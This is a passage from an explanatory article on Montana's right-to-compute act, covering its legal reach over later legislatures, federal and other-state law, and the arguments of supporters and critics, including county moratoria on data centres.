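A company would have much less protection if the Montana legislature adopted the licence or the cap itself. The act's definition of a government entity includes the state and all its branches, but an ordinary statute cannot bind a later legislature, which could repeal the act, exempt the licence from it, or pass the licence and let the newer law prevail. The act constrains counties, cities and state agencies most firmly.

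The company could still argue that the state constitution itself protects computing, as the legislature's findings assert. Judges might give those findings some weight, but they decide for themselves what the constitution means. If Montana's supreme court agreed with the findings, later legislatures would have to respect the right unless voters amended the constitution. New Hampshire's CACR6 would have bound later legislatures as soon as it was adopted, which makes its defeat more significant than the failure of an ordinary bill.

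The act does not affect other states' laws. A developer with computers in Montana would still have to obey California's SB 53 if that law covered it. Congress could also set a national compute threshold that applied in Montana, because federal law overrides state law, and the act disclaims any effect on federal law.

### Supporters and critics

Supporters have compute thresholds specifically in mind. Taylor Barkley and Bryce Chinault work for the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for these laws. In *Right to Compute Explained*, they describe a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, and say that SB 1047 moved in this direction. They concede that the bill's threshold was meant to cover only the largest developers, but think it would have set a "permission slip precedent" for lower thresholds.

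Their example is far from any existing threshold, but their worry about precedent is more reasonable now that California legislators have moved from reporting duties to a proposed cap.

Barkley also wrote the James Madison Institute article, which calls the thresholds in President Biden's executive order "arbitrary" and says the order modelled them on the EU's AI Act. But the order came first, in October 2023, and European negotiators didn't agree on their threshold until that December. The charge of arbitrariness is fairer, because there is little evidence for 10^26 in particular.

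A better argument for the act is that Montana's test puts the burden of proof on the government, which must produce its evidence. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in the newsletter Appleseed AI, points out that courts in the other 49 states would probably presume that legislators had studied the issue before passing an AI law. Montana's requirement could be valuable, given how long GAO waited for such evidence about computer exports. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) makes a similar case and says the right is "not a carveout" for AI companies that cause harm.

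Critics think right-to-compute laws mainly benefit large companies that want to build data centres. Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) quotes Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state laws that override local ones. Zellers says "corporate special interests" want to build the centres and sell their products without limits, and that nobody has an absolute right to do anything, because "your right ends when someone else's right begins". Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports similar warnings.

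The critics have some evidence. Barkley himself argues that states with a right to compute will compete better for computing projects. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, supported New Hampshire's bill in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026). In Ohio, the state chamber of commerce testified for HB 392 and an environmental group, the Alliance for the Great Lakes, testified against it. Montana's law lets governments act against nuisances from data centres, such as constant noise, but a company could argue that higher electricity bills are not legally a nuisance.

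So far, though, the act has not stopped Montana's counties from delaying data centres. Missoula County adopted a pause in 2026, according to News From The States. In a July Flathead Beacon report on a county moratorium, a county attorney said that interim zoning allowed a one-year halt, extendable for another year, but that the county had no authority to ban data centres permanently. Missoula commissioner Josh Slotnick expected trouble from the legislature, which he said has "a proud tradition of undoing what Missoula County has done".
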